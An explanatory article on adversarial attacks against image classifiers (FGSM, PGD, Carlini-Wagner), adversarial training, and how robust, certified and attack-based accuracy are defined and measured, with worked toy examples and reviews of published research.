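# Adversarial Training with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner Examples, and How Accuracy on Adversarial Inputs Is Measured

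## Attacks on classifiers and training on attacked data

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and small, deliberate changes to the pixels can make them return the wrong label even when a person would notice nothing odd. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a particular classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training is the best-known defence. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the altered images the labels of the originals. Accuracy on adversarial examples is harder to measure than ordinary accuracy, because each example comes from an attack on a particular network, and more training may leave that network vulnerable to different changes.

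Most of the experiments use three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in colour, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, so every experiment on it takes far more computation.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example", found such examples with a slow numerical optimiser and mixed them into the training of a small digit classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimiser with a single quick step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which made it practical to attack a network throughout training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards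 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a much stronger attack, now called CW. It succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then framed adversarial training as a contest between an attack and a network. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step relative of FGSM. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still start from this framing, and *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes PGD as the default attack for training.

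### The classifier and its input gradient

A network with weights θ turns an image x into one number per class, called the logits Z(x)₁, Z(x)₂ and so on. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one, and the classifier returns the class with the largest probability. During training, a loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the output is when the correct label is y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves them a small step in the opposite direction.

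An attack holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This input gradient, ∇ₓL, measures how fast the loss would rise if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Moving the pixels along this gradient increases the network's error.

A linear classifier with three inputs and weights (1, −2, 3) is small enough to check by hand. Its score is the weighted sum of the inputs. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), which belongs to class A, has a score of 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the classifier labels it correctly. The standard two-class loss for an input from class A is log(1 + e^(−score)). Here the loss is about 0.51, and its gradient with respect to the input is about (−0.40, 0.80, −1.20).

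### Limits on the change, and access to the network

An attack is trivial without a limit on how much it can change the image, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. Researchers therefore set a perturbation limit, ε, and measure the change by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The L0 norm, which counts the altered pixels, appears less often. On CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ limit is 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each colour value has 256 possible levels, so an attack may change it by up to eight levels. Some papers keep the scale of 0 to 255 and write the same limit as ε = 8.

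Perturbation limits differ considerably between datasets. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the common L∞ limit is 0.3, which is tolerable because the digits are almost pure black and white. An attack that can change every pixel by 0.5 or more can turn any image uniform grey, and Mądry and colleagues used this to question an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7.

The L2 and L∞ limits also allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.5 rules out that change but allows a single value to move by 0.5, about sixteen times as far as the L∞ limit allows. Neither norm is a good model of human vision, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which is best.

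Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test against the worst case. The attacks here depend mainly on access to the weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs.

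One black-box method is to create adversarial examples using a substitute network and send them to the real target. This can work because examples made against one network often fool others. Szegedy and colleagues made examples against each of six MNIST classifiers and fed them to the other five, and the error they caused ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. FGSM, PGD and CW all need the input gradient, so they are white-box attacks on the network that supplies it. For any other network, the same images are a black-box test, which is usually much easier to pass.

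Attacks can also be targeted, aiming at a wrong class that the attacker picks in advance, or untargeted, where any wrong class will do.

### FGSM: one signed step

FGSM assumes that the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the pixels near the original image. Under an L∞ limit each pixel has its own allowance, so if the loss really were linear the worst possible change would spend every allowance in full, each in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters. The formula is

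x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

and the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the loss on the image with its correct label.
2. Compute the input gradient.
3. Replace each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1 according to its sign.
4. Multiply by ε, add the result to the image, and clip any pixel that has left the valid range.

In the small example the signs are (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1 the input moves to (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), its score becomes 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.2, and the classifier returns B. The score fell by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6. Any ε above 0.4/6, about 0.067, would also have changed the output to B.

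Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the average size of a weight is m and there are n inputs, the score can move by εmn. The limit on each pixel stays fixed as n grows, so many tiny changes add up in a large image. If the example had 3,072 inputs instead of three, with the same average weight, the score could move by 614 rather than 0.6. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

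For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the limit. For a deep network it only approximates that change, because the loss function is curved. An experiment by Carlini and Wagner gives some idea of how much a single step can miss. They used FGSM to try to push images into a randomly chosen wrong class, allowing any ε. It succeeded on 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, while an iterated version succeeded on all of them.

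### PGD: many steps inside the same limit

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With step size α, and Π standing for the operation that returns a point to the permitted region, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
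4. Project: set any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the limit, and clip to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In the same small example, PGD runs with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and a random start at (0.55, 0.22, 0.02). The first step leads to (0.50, 0.27, 0.0), where projection stops the third input at its lower bound. The second leads to (0.45, 0.30, 0.0) and the third to (0.40, 0.30, 0.0), the same corner that FGSM reached in one step. PGD has no advantage over FGSM on a linear classifier. On a curved loss, the gradient's signs change between steps, and PGD can adjust its direction accordingly.

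Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, where their perturbation limit was 8. Later CIFAR-10 training typically uses slightly more steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-step attack as common, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) trains its baseline networks with 10 steps and tests them with 20.

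For any given network, it is not known how close PGD comes to finding the worst permitted change. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of test images, starting from 100,000 random points for each. The runs ended at many different points but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that PGD might miss isolated points with far higher loss. PGD's failure on an image is therefore evidence of robustness but not proof, and a network's accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on its accuracy under every permitted change.

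### CW: the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD search for the change to an input that most increases the classifier's loss, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. CW searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. *AttackBench* (2024) calls FGSM and PGD fixed-budget attacks and CW a minimum-norm attack.

The minimum-norm problem is harder. "The classifier must return class t" is a yes-or-no condition with no useful gradient, and projection cannot enforce it. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a penalty. Their L2 attack, the most widely used of three versions, minimises

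‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The first term is the squared size of the change to the image. The second uses a logit margin, f, which is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class t. While another class has a higher logit than t, f is positive, and reducing it moves the image toward class t. Once the logit of t exceeds all others by κ, f stops falling and the attack can only reduce the size of the change. With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's standard setting, the result lies barely across the boundary between classes. A larger κ produces a more confident misclassification but requires a larger change, and Carlini and Wagner used such examples to fool networks other than the one under attack. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the other classes.

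The weight c sets the balance. If it is too small the attack never changes the label, and if it is too large the search rushes across the boundary and ends up further away than necessary. The best value differs from image to image, so the attack has to look for it:

1. Pick a value of c.
2. Write the candidate image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w.
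3. Minimise the formula over w with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser.
4. If the label changed, record the size of the change and try a smaller c. Otherwise try a larger one.
5. After the last round, keep the closest success and round its pixels to whole brightness levels.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalty functions, running 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimiser steps in each. Cross-entropy, which most earlier work had used, performed worst, which is why their attack uses logits instead. Around a confidently classified image, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small that the optimiser makes progress only if c is very large, and the same c is then far too large near the decision boundary.

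In the three-input example, the minimum-norm change can be calculated without a search. The nearest point in L2 distance where the score reaches zero is about (0.471, 0.257, 0.014), at a distance of 0.4/√14, or about 0.107. The FGSM change was longer, at 0.173, because it changed every input by the maximum allowed. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, FGSM would have failed, leaving a score of 0.1 and the label A, while the minimum L2 distance would still be 0.107.

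Minimum-norm attacks have a practical advantage in testing. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that one run is enough to calculate accuracy at any perturbation limit chosen afterwards, by counting the images whose nearest adversarial example lies beyond that limit. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each limit.

The name "CW" now covers two procedures. Mądry and colleagues took only the margin function from the original attack, used PGD to maximise the error within their usual L∞ limit, and labelled the result CW in their tables. Bartoldson and colleagues also run PGD on the CW loss. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* reports a "CW-20" with 20 steps, a step size of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, which fits the PGD version and not the original. An accuracy "under CW" at 8/255 therefore usually comes from an attack with a fixed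 perturbation limit and tens of steps, not the tens of thousands used in the original.

### Two ways to train on attacked images

The simpler procedure is retraining on stored examples. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied it with several attacks, CW and FGSM among them:

1. Train a network on the original images.
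2. Attack the finished network, usually once for each training image, and save the results.
3. Give each saved image the label of its original, its inherited label.
4. Add the saved images to the training set. For CIFAR-10 this can mean 50,000 originals plus 50,000 adversarial images.
5. Train the classifier again on the enlarged set.

The saved images never change, although the network does. In adversarial training proper, the attack starts afresh on the current weights at every step:

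1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Attack each image using the network as it stands now.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their inherited labels.
4. Update the weights to reduce that loss.
5. Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of this second procedure as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

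The attacker looks for the permitted change δ that gives the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep even that loss low (the outer minimum). If the inner maximum for an image were small enough, no adversarial example for that image could exist within the limit. PGD only approximates the maximum, so in practice a low loss on PGD examples does not guarantee this.

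Step 4 also involves an approximation, because the update treats the attacked image as fixed even though changing the weights would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, but neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images kept falling during training.

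The three-input classifier shows why it matters whether the examples are stored or new. The stored example is (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), and its loss under the old weights is 0.80. If retraining changes the weights to (1, 1, −5), the new classifier gives the original input a score of 0.2 and the stored example a score of 0.7. It labels both correctly, and the loss on the stored example drops to 0.40. In a fresh attack, meaning one on the finished classifier, the gradient has different signs, so FGSM moves the original input to (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), where the score is −0.5. The worst loss within the limit has risen from 0.80 to 0.97. The new weights therefore reduce the loss used in retraining on the stored example but increase the loss that the min-max objective is meant to minimize. These numbers are invented, and experiments are needed to show how often real networks end up like this.

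Some methods mix the two procedures. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and continuously replaced a random part of it. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on the clean image and its FGSM version equally, and recomputed the FGSM version against the current network. Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images.

### What each procedure costs

Retraining on stored examples requires one attack per image and a second round of training on a larger set. A slow attack is practical because it runs only once per image.

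Adversarial training runs an attack at every update, which adds computation. An ordinary update needs one forward and backward pass through the network. FGSM adds a second, and PGD with K steps adds K. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a training iteration with a 10-step attack at nine times that of a regular one. This is a little below the eleven times that counting passes suggests, probably because an attack step does not need the gradients of the weights. More hardware can speed up training only to a point. Computers can attack many images at once, but the steps for any one image must run in order, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes, because each starts from the result of the one before. Timings in the same paper imply that a pass over the training data takes about 110 seconds with 40 PGD steps and about 13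 seconds with three.

PGD training can also require a larger network than ordinary training does. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks, which learned well enough from ordinary images, could return the same class for every input after PGD training.

Several methods try to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. One is to train with FGSM, but the model can suddenly lose its resistance to PGD. Another is "free" adversarial training, used in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which replays each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

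CW is too slow for this loop. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) timed it in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, using nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. On a batch of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it needed about 36,000 gradient computations and half an hour on one graphics card. At that rate, a single pass over the 50,000 training images would take roughly 25 hours, which is practical if the examples are stored for reuse. Generating new examples for thirty passes, a short training run, would take a month. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack took over 35 hours. Newer graphics cards are much faster, but they also speed up PGD, so the ratio between the two attacks' running times remains.

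Stopping CW early works poorly. On ImageNet, 100 steps with a single fixed c produced an average perturbation about twice as large as the full search did. It is also hard to choose a good c in advance. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values, so the best c would change during training.

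CW also solves a different problem from the min-max objective, which requires the highest-loss point within a fixed perturbation limit. CW with κ = 0 returns a point that the network only just mislabels, and if the image is already well protected, that point may lie outside the limit.

Rony and colleagues showed that minimum-norm examples can still be useful in training if a faster attack generates them. Their attack takes a gradient step and places the result on a sphere around the original image. It then shrinks the sphere by 5% if the last point fooled the network and enlarges it by 5% if not. In a hundred steps, it comes close to CW or beats it, without using a weight c. They ran this attack at every training step and capped the size of the change. The resulting networks resisted L2 attacks better than the published networks of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favors their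 method, since Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ changes.

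## What it means to predict the true label of an adversarial example

An adversarial example for a classifier f is an altered image that f mislabels, so f scores 0% on its own adversarial examples, however it was trained. If f labels an altered image correctly, that image is not an adversarial example for f, even if another network mislabels it. So the claim that a retrained classifier predicts the true labels of adversarial examples cannot be literally true of its own adversarial examples.

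The claim that a network f predicts the true label of adversarial examples makes sense if the examples came from an attack on another network, which may be an earlier version of f. The claim then covers a finite list of images. It also makes sense, and is much stronger, if it means that f correctly labels every image an attacker could submit within the perturbation limit, whether or not any attack has found it. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each colour value, and so up to about 10^3780 versions of a single image.

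### Four measures of accuracy

Take a test set of images x with labels y, and let B(x) stand for all valid images within ε of x. Clean accuracy is the share of test images with f(x) = y. Four other measures concern altered images:

- **Accuracy on stored examples** is the share of a fixed set of altered images x′ with f(x′) = y. The images come from an attack on a different network.
- **Accuracy under an attack** A is the share of test images with f(A(f, x, y)) = y. The attack works on f itself, so its output changes whenever f does.
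- **Robust accuracy** is the share of test images for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).
- **Certified accuracy** is the share of test images for which someone has proved that f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls robust accuracy "astuteness". Theorists often work with adversarial classification risk, which is one minus robust accuracy. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) defines this risk as the expected error when an adversary who knows both the classifier and the label can move each point by up to ε.

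On the same test images and with the same limit, certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy, because any image covered by a valid proof is robust. Robust accuracy is at most the accuracy under any attack confined to B(x), because no such attack can find a version of a robust image that f mislabels. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, because B(x) includes the unaltered image.

Accuracy on stored examples is also an upper bound, provided the set contains one altered version of every test image and all of them lie within the limit. The bound is usually loose because nobody searched for the weaknesses of f. If the testers keep only the images that fooled the original network, the score is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, because those images may be harder or easier than the rest.

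The original CW attack can break the ordering because it has no limit on the size of its changes. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) treats CW as an unbounded attack for this reason. For the three-input classifier from the previous section, with weights (1, −2, 3), no change within an L∞ limit of 0.05 can alter the predicted label of the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), so the input counts as robust. CW still finds a point with the wrong label, but it moves the third value by 0.086, which exceeds the limit. A tester who counts this as a failure will report an accuracy of 0% under CW and a robust accuracy of 100% for the same input.

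Counting only the CW examples that fall within the limit restores the ordering but misses some failures. If the L∞ limit in the same example rises to 0.07, FGSM succeeds. The CW example still lies outside the limit because CW minimised the L2 length of the change, not its largest entry. The tester would then wrongly record the model as robust on this input. Another solution is to report the size of the changes instead of a percentage. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports model accuracy for L∞ attacks and the median size of the successful change for L2 attacks.

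### Ten images and three attacks

Suppose a classifier labels ten unaltered test images correctly, and a tester attacks it with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner (CW), using the same perturbation limit for each. CW here means the version that runs PGD on the margin loss.

| Attack | Images it fools the classifier on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1, 2 | 80% |
| PGD | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| CW | 1, 3, 5 | 70% |
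| Best of the three for each image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

An attacker can try all three attacks on an image and submit whichever result works, so the relevant accuracy is 50%. The lowest accuracy under a single attack, 60%, doesn't count the error on image 5, and the 70% average doesn't correspond to any attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this image-by-image reporting partly because it prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one defence does better against one attack and worse against another. It also notes that accuracy under the worst single attack is often very close to the combined figure in practice.

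In principle, the gap can be very large. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes a software tool for combining attacks in this way, gives the extreme case. If there are n images and n attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on only one image, different for each attack, then every attack has an error rate of 1/n but the combined error rate is 100%.

Robust accuracy in the ten-image example is at most 50%, and a fourth attack might lower that bound. Suppose a proof shows that the model classifies images 8, 9 and 10 correctly under every allowed perturbation. Certified accuracy is then 30%, and robust accuracy is 30%, 40% or 50%, depending on whether images 6 and 7 have adversarial examples that no one has found.

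The three attacks also produce nine altered images that fooled the classifier. If the developer retrains on these images and the new classifier labels all nine correctly, its accuracy on stored examples is 100%, but its accuracy under a new run of the same attacks could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Inherited labels and oracle labels

All of these measures compare the output with y, the label of the original image, which may not be the true label of the altered image. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) makes this distinction explicit by introducing an oracle, which is whatever process generates the correct labels for a task. For photographs, the oracle is usually a group of people. For malicious PDF files, it can be a virtual machine that opens the file and records what the file does.

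By Wang and colleagues' definition, an altered input is an adversarial example only if the classifier's output changes, the alteration is small by the oracle's measure of similarity, and the oracle's label stays the same. Most earlier researchers had left out the last condition. Wang and colleagues pointed out that these researchers had therefore assumed that a small enough alteration almost never changes the oracle's label.

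Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare the output f(x′) with:

- the classifier's own output on the original, f(x), which they call the prediction-change definition;
- the true label of the original, the corrupted-instance definition;
- the true label of the altered input itself, the error-region definition.

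Researchers normally report robust accuracy using the corrupted-instance definition, which relies on the inherited label. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still uses the definition under that name. All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original and the true label never changes within the perturbation limit. If either condition fails, they can give very different answers.

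Diochnos and colleagues studied the differences on strings of bits, where the true label is easy to compute. Suppose the true label is 1 when the first three bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. A classifier that applies this rule labels every string correctly. An attacker who may flip one bit can turn 111 into a string with the label 0, and can turn 011, 101 or 110 into 111. These are four of the eight equally likely combinations of the first three bits, so the classifier's robust accuracy is only 50% if each altered string inherits the original's label.

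Inherited labels can also make a bad classifier look good. Suppose the true label is simply the first bit, but the classifier outputs 1 only if the first twenty bits are all 1. If an input starts with 0, about ten of its first twenty bits will be 0, and the attacker has to flip all of them to change the output. The classifier therefore looks very robust on this input when judged by inherited labels. But a single flip of the first bit almost always causes an error, because the true label changes to 1 while the output stays 0.

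Diochnos and colleagues concluded that the error-region definition should be the default and that the other two are ways of approximating it. That definition is hard to apply in practice, because an attack may try thousands of altered images and people can't label them all.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) uses a narrower definition. It counts a change as adversarial only if the classifier labelled the original input correctly, the reference labeller gives the altered input the same label as the original, and the classifier gives it a different one. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same, and notes that the ideal labeller then has no adversarial perturbations. This requirement removes the unfair penalty on the perfect three-bit classifier, but it misses the twenty-bit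 classifier's mistake, because the flip that exposes the mistake changes the true label and so does not count as adversarial.

The choice of definition affects a well-known dispute over whether robustness conflicts with accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that, for a simple artificial task, a classifier cannot have both high ordinary accuracy and high robustness. Suggala and colleagues replied that the scoring method can create such a conflict. If two nearby points have different true labels, an accurate classifier has to change its output between them, but scoring by inherited labels counts that change as a lack of robustness.

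They proved that the conflict disappears under their definition if the reference labeller is as accurate as the data allow. With inherited labels, they could prove this only under a margin condition, which requires that the best possible decision rule not change its label within ε of any image, except for a set of images with zero probability. They also showed that without this condition, putting enough weight on adversarial errors leads training away from the most accurate classifier.

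A small experiment illustrated the result. The data filled two squares separated by a gap. The best boundary was one unit from the nearest edge of each square, and 30% of the labels were random errors. Adversarial training with a perturbation limit of up to 1 reached the lowest possible error of 30%. With larger limits, the error could rise. Suggala and colleagues left open whether MNIST and CIFAR-10 meet the margin condition at the limits researchers normally use.

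### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

A classifier can fail on an altered image in two ways. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the alteration changes the classifier's output but not the oracle's label. FGSM, PGD and CW are designed to find examples of this kind. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the classifier's output stays the same even though the oracle's label has changed. For example, a few added strokes might turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 while the classifier still returns 3.

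A classifier gets credit for an invariance-based example under inherited labels. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No attack can change its output, so it has no sensitivity-based examples, but it misclassifies every image from another class. A more realistic case is an MNIST classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. Rounding removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust under an L∞ limit. But it can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one that they read as a 4.

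Jacobsen and colleagues also built a case in which a nearly perfect classifier fails in both ways. The task is to tell points on an inner sphere of radius 1 from points on an outer sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures the distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates, and it scores close to 100% on ordinary test points. An attacker can shift some of an outer point's length into the ten ignored coordinates, so that the classifier calls it an inner point while it stays on the outer sphere. An attacker can also add length to an inner point in the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still calls it an inner point. A test that checks only for changed outputs would miss this second failure.

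A one-dimensional example shows the effect of too large a limit. Suppose each image is a single brightness value between 0 and 1, and the oracle labels it dark up to 0.4 and light above that. The dark images in the dataset have values from 0 to 0.3, and the light ones from 0.9 to 1. A classifier's boundary is at 0.6.

With a limit of 0.25, dark images can reach 0.55 and light images can fall to 0.65. The classifier's output never changes under these perturbations, and its robust accuracy by inherited labels is 100%. But if an attacker brightens an image from 0.3 to 0.5, the oracle labels it light and the classifier labels it dark. Any other classifier with a perfect score at this limit must make the same mistake, because it has to label every image up to 0.55 dark to get that score. A classifier identical to the oracle would be marked wrong on every dark image above 0.15.

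A smaller limit avoids this contradiction but constrains the classifier less. With a limit of 0.1, the requirements on dark images stop at 0.4, where the oracle's label changes, and those on light images stop at 0.8. A classifier with its boundary at 0.75 would meet these requirements but label an image with value 0.7 dark, even though the oracle labels everything above 0.4 light.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes the general argument. For each image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its oracle label.

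1. Suppose some larger change leaves the oracle's label alone. This happens whenever the norm does not match the oracle's idea of similarity.
2. If training makes the classifier constant only up to ε*(x) or less, nothing in the training objective rules out a mistake on the larger, harmless change. This would be a sensitivity-based example.
3. If training makes the classifier constant beyond ε*(x), it must mislabel the smaller change that altered the oracle's label. This is an invariance-based example.

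Steps 2 and 3 differ in strength, because a classifier robust beyond ε*(x) must contradict the oracle, while one robust over a smaller distance only might. The argument shows that raising a norm limit is not a way to reach a good classifier. It does not rule out good classifiers, since one that matched the oracle everywhere would have neither kind of example.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that replacing the norm with a distance that matches the oracle's labels is no easier than the original classification task. Such a distance would always place images with the same oracle label closer together than images with different labels. One labelled image from each class would then be enough to classify any other image, by giving it the label of the nearest one.

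In photographs, the L2 length of a change can be a poor guide to whether the true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple using a change of L2 length 19, while random noise of the same length was invisible. For the same reason, a correct robustness proof can guarantee a wrong label. One MNIST classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ limit of 0.4, yet it agreed with human labellers on only 12% of 50 digits that one of the researchers had redrawn by hand within that limit. The proof guarantees the original digit's label, which was no longer right for many of the redrawn digits.

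### Inherited labels as a training signal

Adversarial training also trains the network on the inherited label, so a wrong label affects the weights as well as the score. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) divides the images within a perturbation limit into an oracle-invariant set, where the oracle's label stays the same, and an oracle-sensitive set, where it changes. These sets depend only on the original image, the limit and the oracle, whereas sensitivity-based and invariance-based examples also depend on a classifier.

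One paper treats all changes to CIFAR-10 images within 8/255 as oracle-invariant, meaning that a person would still give the image the same label, because the altered images look the same as the originals. At 32/255, many attacks change what a person would see. Changes of 16/255 are harder to categorize because some altered images look untouched and others do not. In one example, an attack made a frog look partly like a deer, and standard adversarial training would teach the network to label the image a frog.

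Addepalli and colleagues linked this conflict to a loss of clean accuracy. With PGD training, raising the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9% and raised accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 16/255 from 15.8% to 26.7%. The larger limit also makes the training problem harder even where every label is right, so these figures do not show how much of the loss comes from wrong labels.

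Their ideal classifier would return the original label on the oracle-invariant set and the new label on the oracle-sensitive set, and could return any label for images that have no clear one. Since people cannot label images during training, their method uses the network's prediction on a more strongly altered image in place of the oracle's. To test at 16/255, they relied on gradient-free attacks, which seldom change what a person sees. These attacks can also be weaker, so a network that scores well against them may still fail on other images whose true label has not changed.

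Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of label more directly in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They retrained an MNIST network on up to 500 images that an algorithm had altered to try to change the digit. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.9% to 7.9% when the altered images kept their original labels, but only to 95.0% when human volunteers labeled them. These images were meant to have a new true label, so the result is an extreme case and does not describe ordinary PGD training.

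Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argued that inherited labels are a problem even when the altered image still looks most like its original class. They treat the true label as a set of probabilities. For example, a clear picture might be a frog with probability 1, but after an attack it might be a frog with probability 0.9 and something else with probability 0.1. If many such altered images were labeled by drawing from these probabilities, a tenth of them would get a label other than frog. Adversarial training labels them all as frogs, so in this sense a tenth of the labels are wrong.

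The argument runs as follows:

1. An attack lowers the probability that an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, gives to the original label.
2. The true probabilities of the altered image therefore differ from those of the original.
3. The training label does not change.
4. The difference between the true probabilities and the assigned labels sets a minimum on the share of wrong labels.

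For an attack on the ideal classifier, Dong and colleagues derived this lower bound on label noise, which holds with probability 1 − β:

(ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √( log(2/β) / 2N )

Here q is the average true probability of the labels in the original dataset, and N is the number of training images. L limits how quickly the true probability of the label can change from one image to a nearby one, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability within the perturbation limit. The bound grows as the original images become more ambiguous and, for small ε, as the perturbation gets larger. If every original image is unambiguous, q is 1 and the bound does not guarantee any label noise.

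The proof requires the probability to curve upward in every direction around each image, which is a strong assumption for real photographs. Dong and colleagues extended the bound to attacks on a trained network, arguing that such a network approximates the true probabilities. The extended bound subtracts further error terms that also grow with ε, and these can push it below zero, making it uninformative.

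The experiments give the idea some independent support. Dong and colleagues altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images by attacking an adversarially trained network, then ran ordinary training on the resulting fixed set. With changes of 16/255, the network overfitted noticeably, and its test error fell and later rose again. It did not overfit noticeably on the unaltered images. Gaussian noise of up to 80/255 caused no such overfitting either, so altering the pixels is not enough to cause it. Label noise would produce this pattern, although the experiment measured test error and not the labels.

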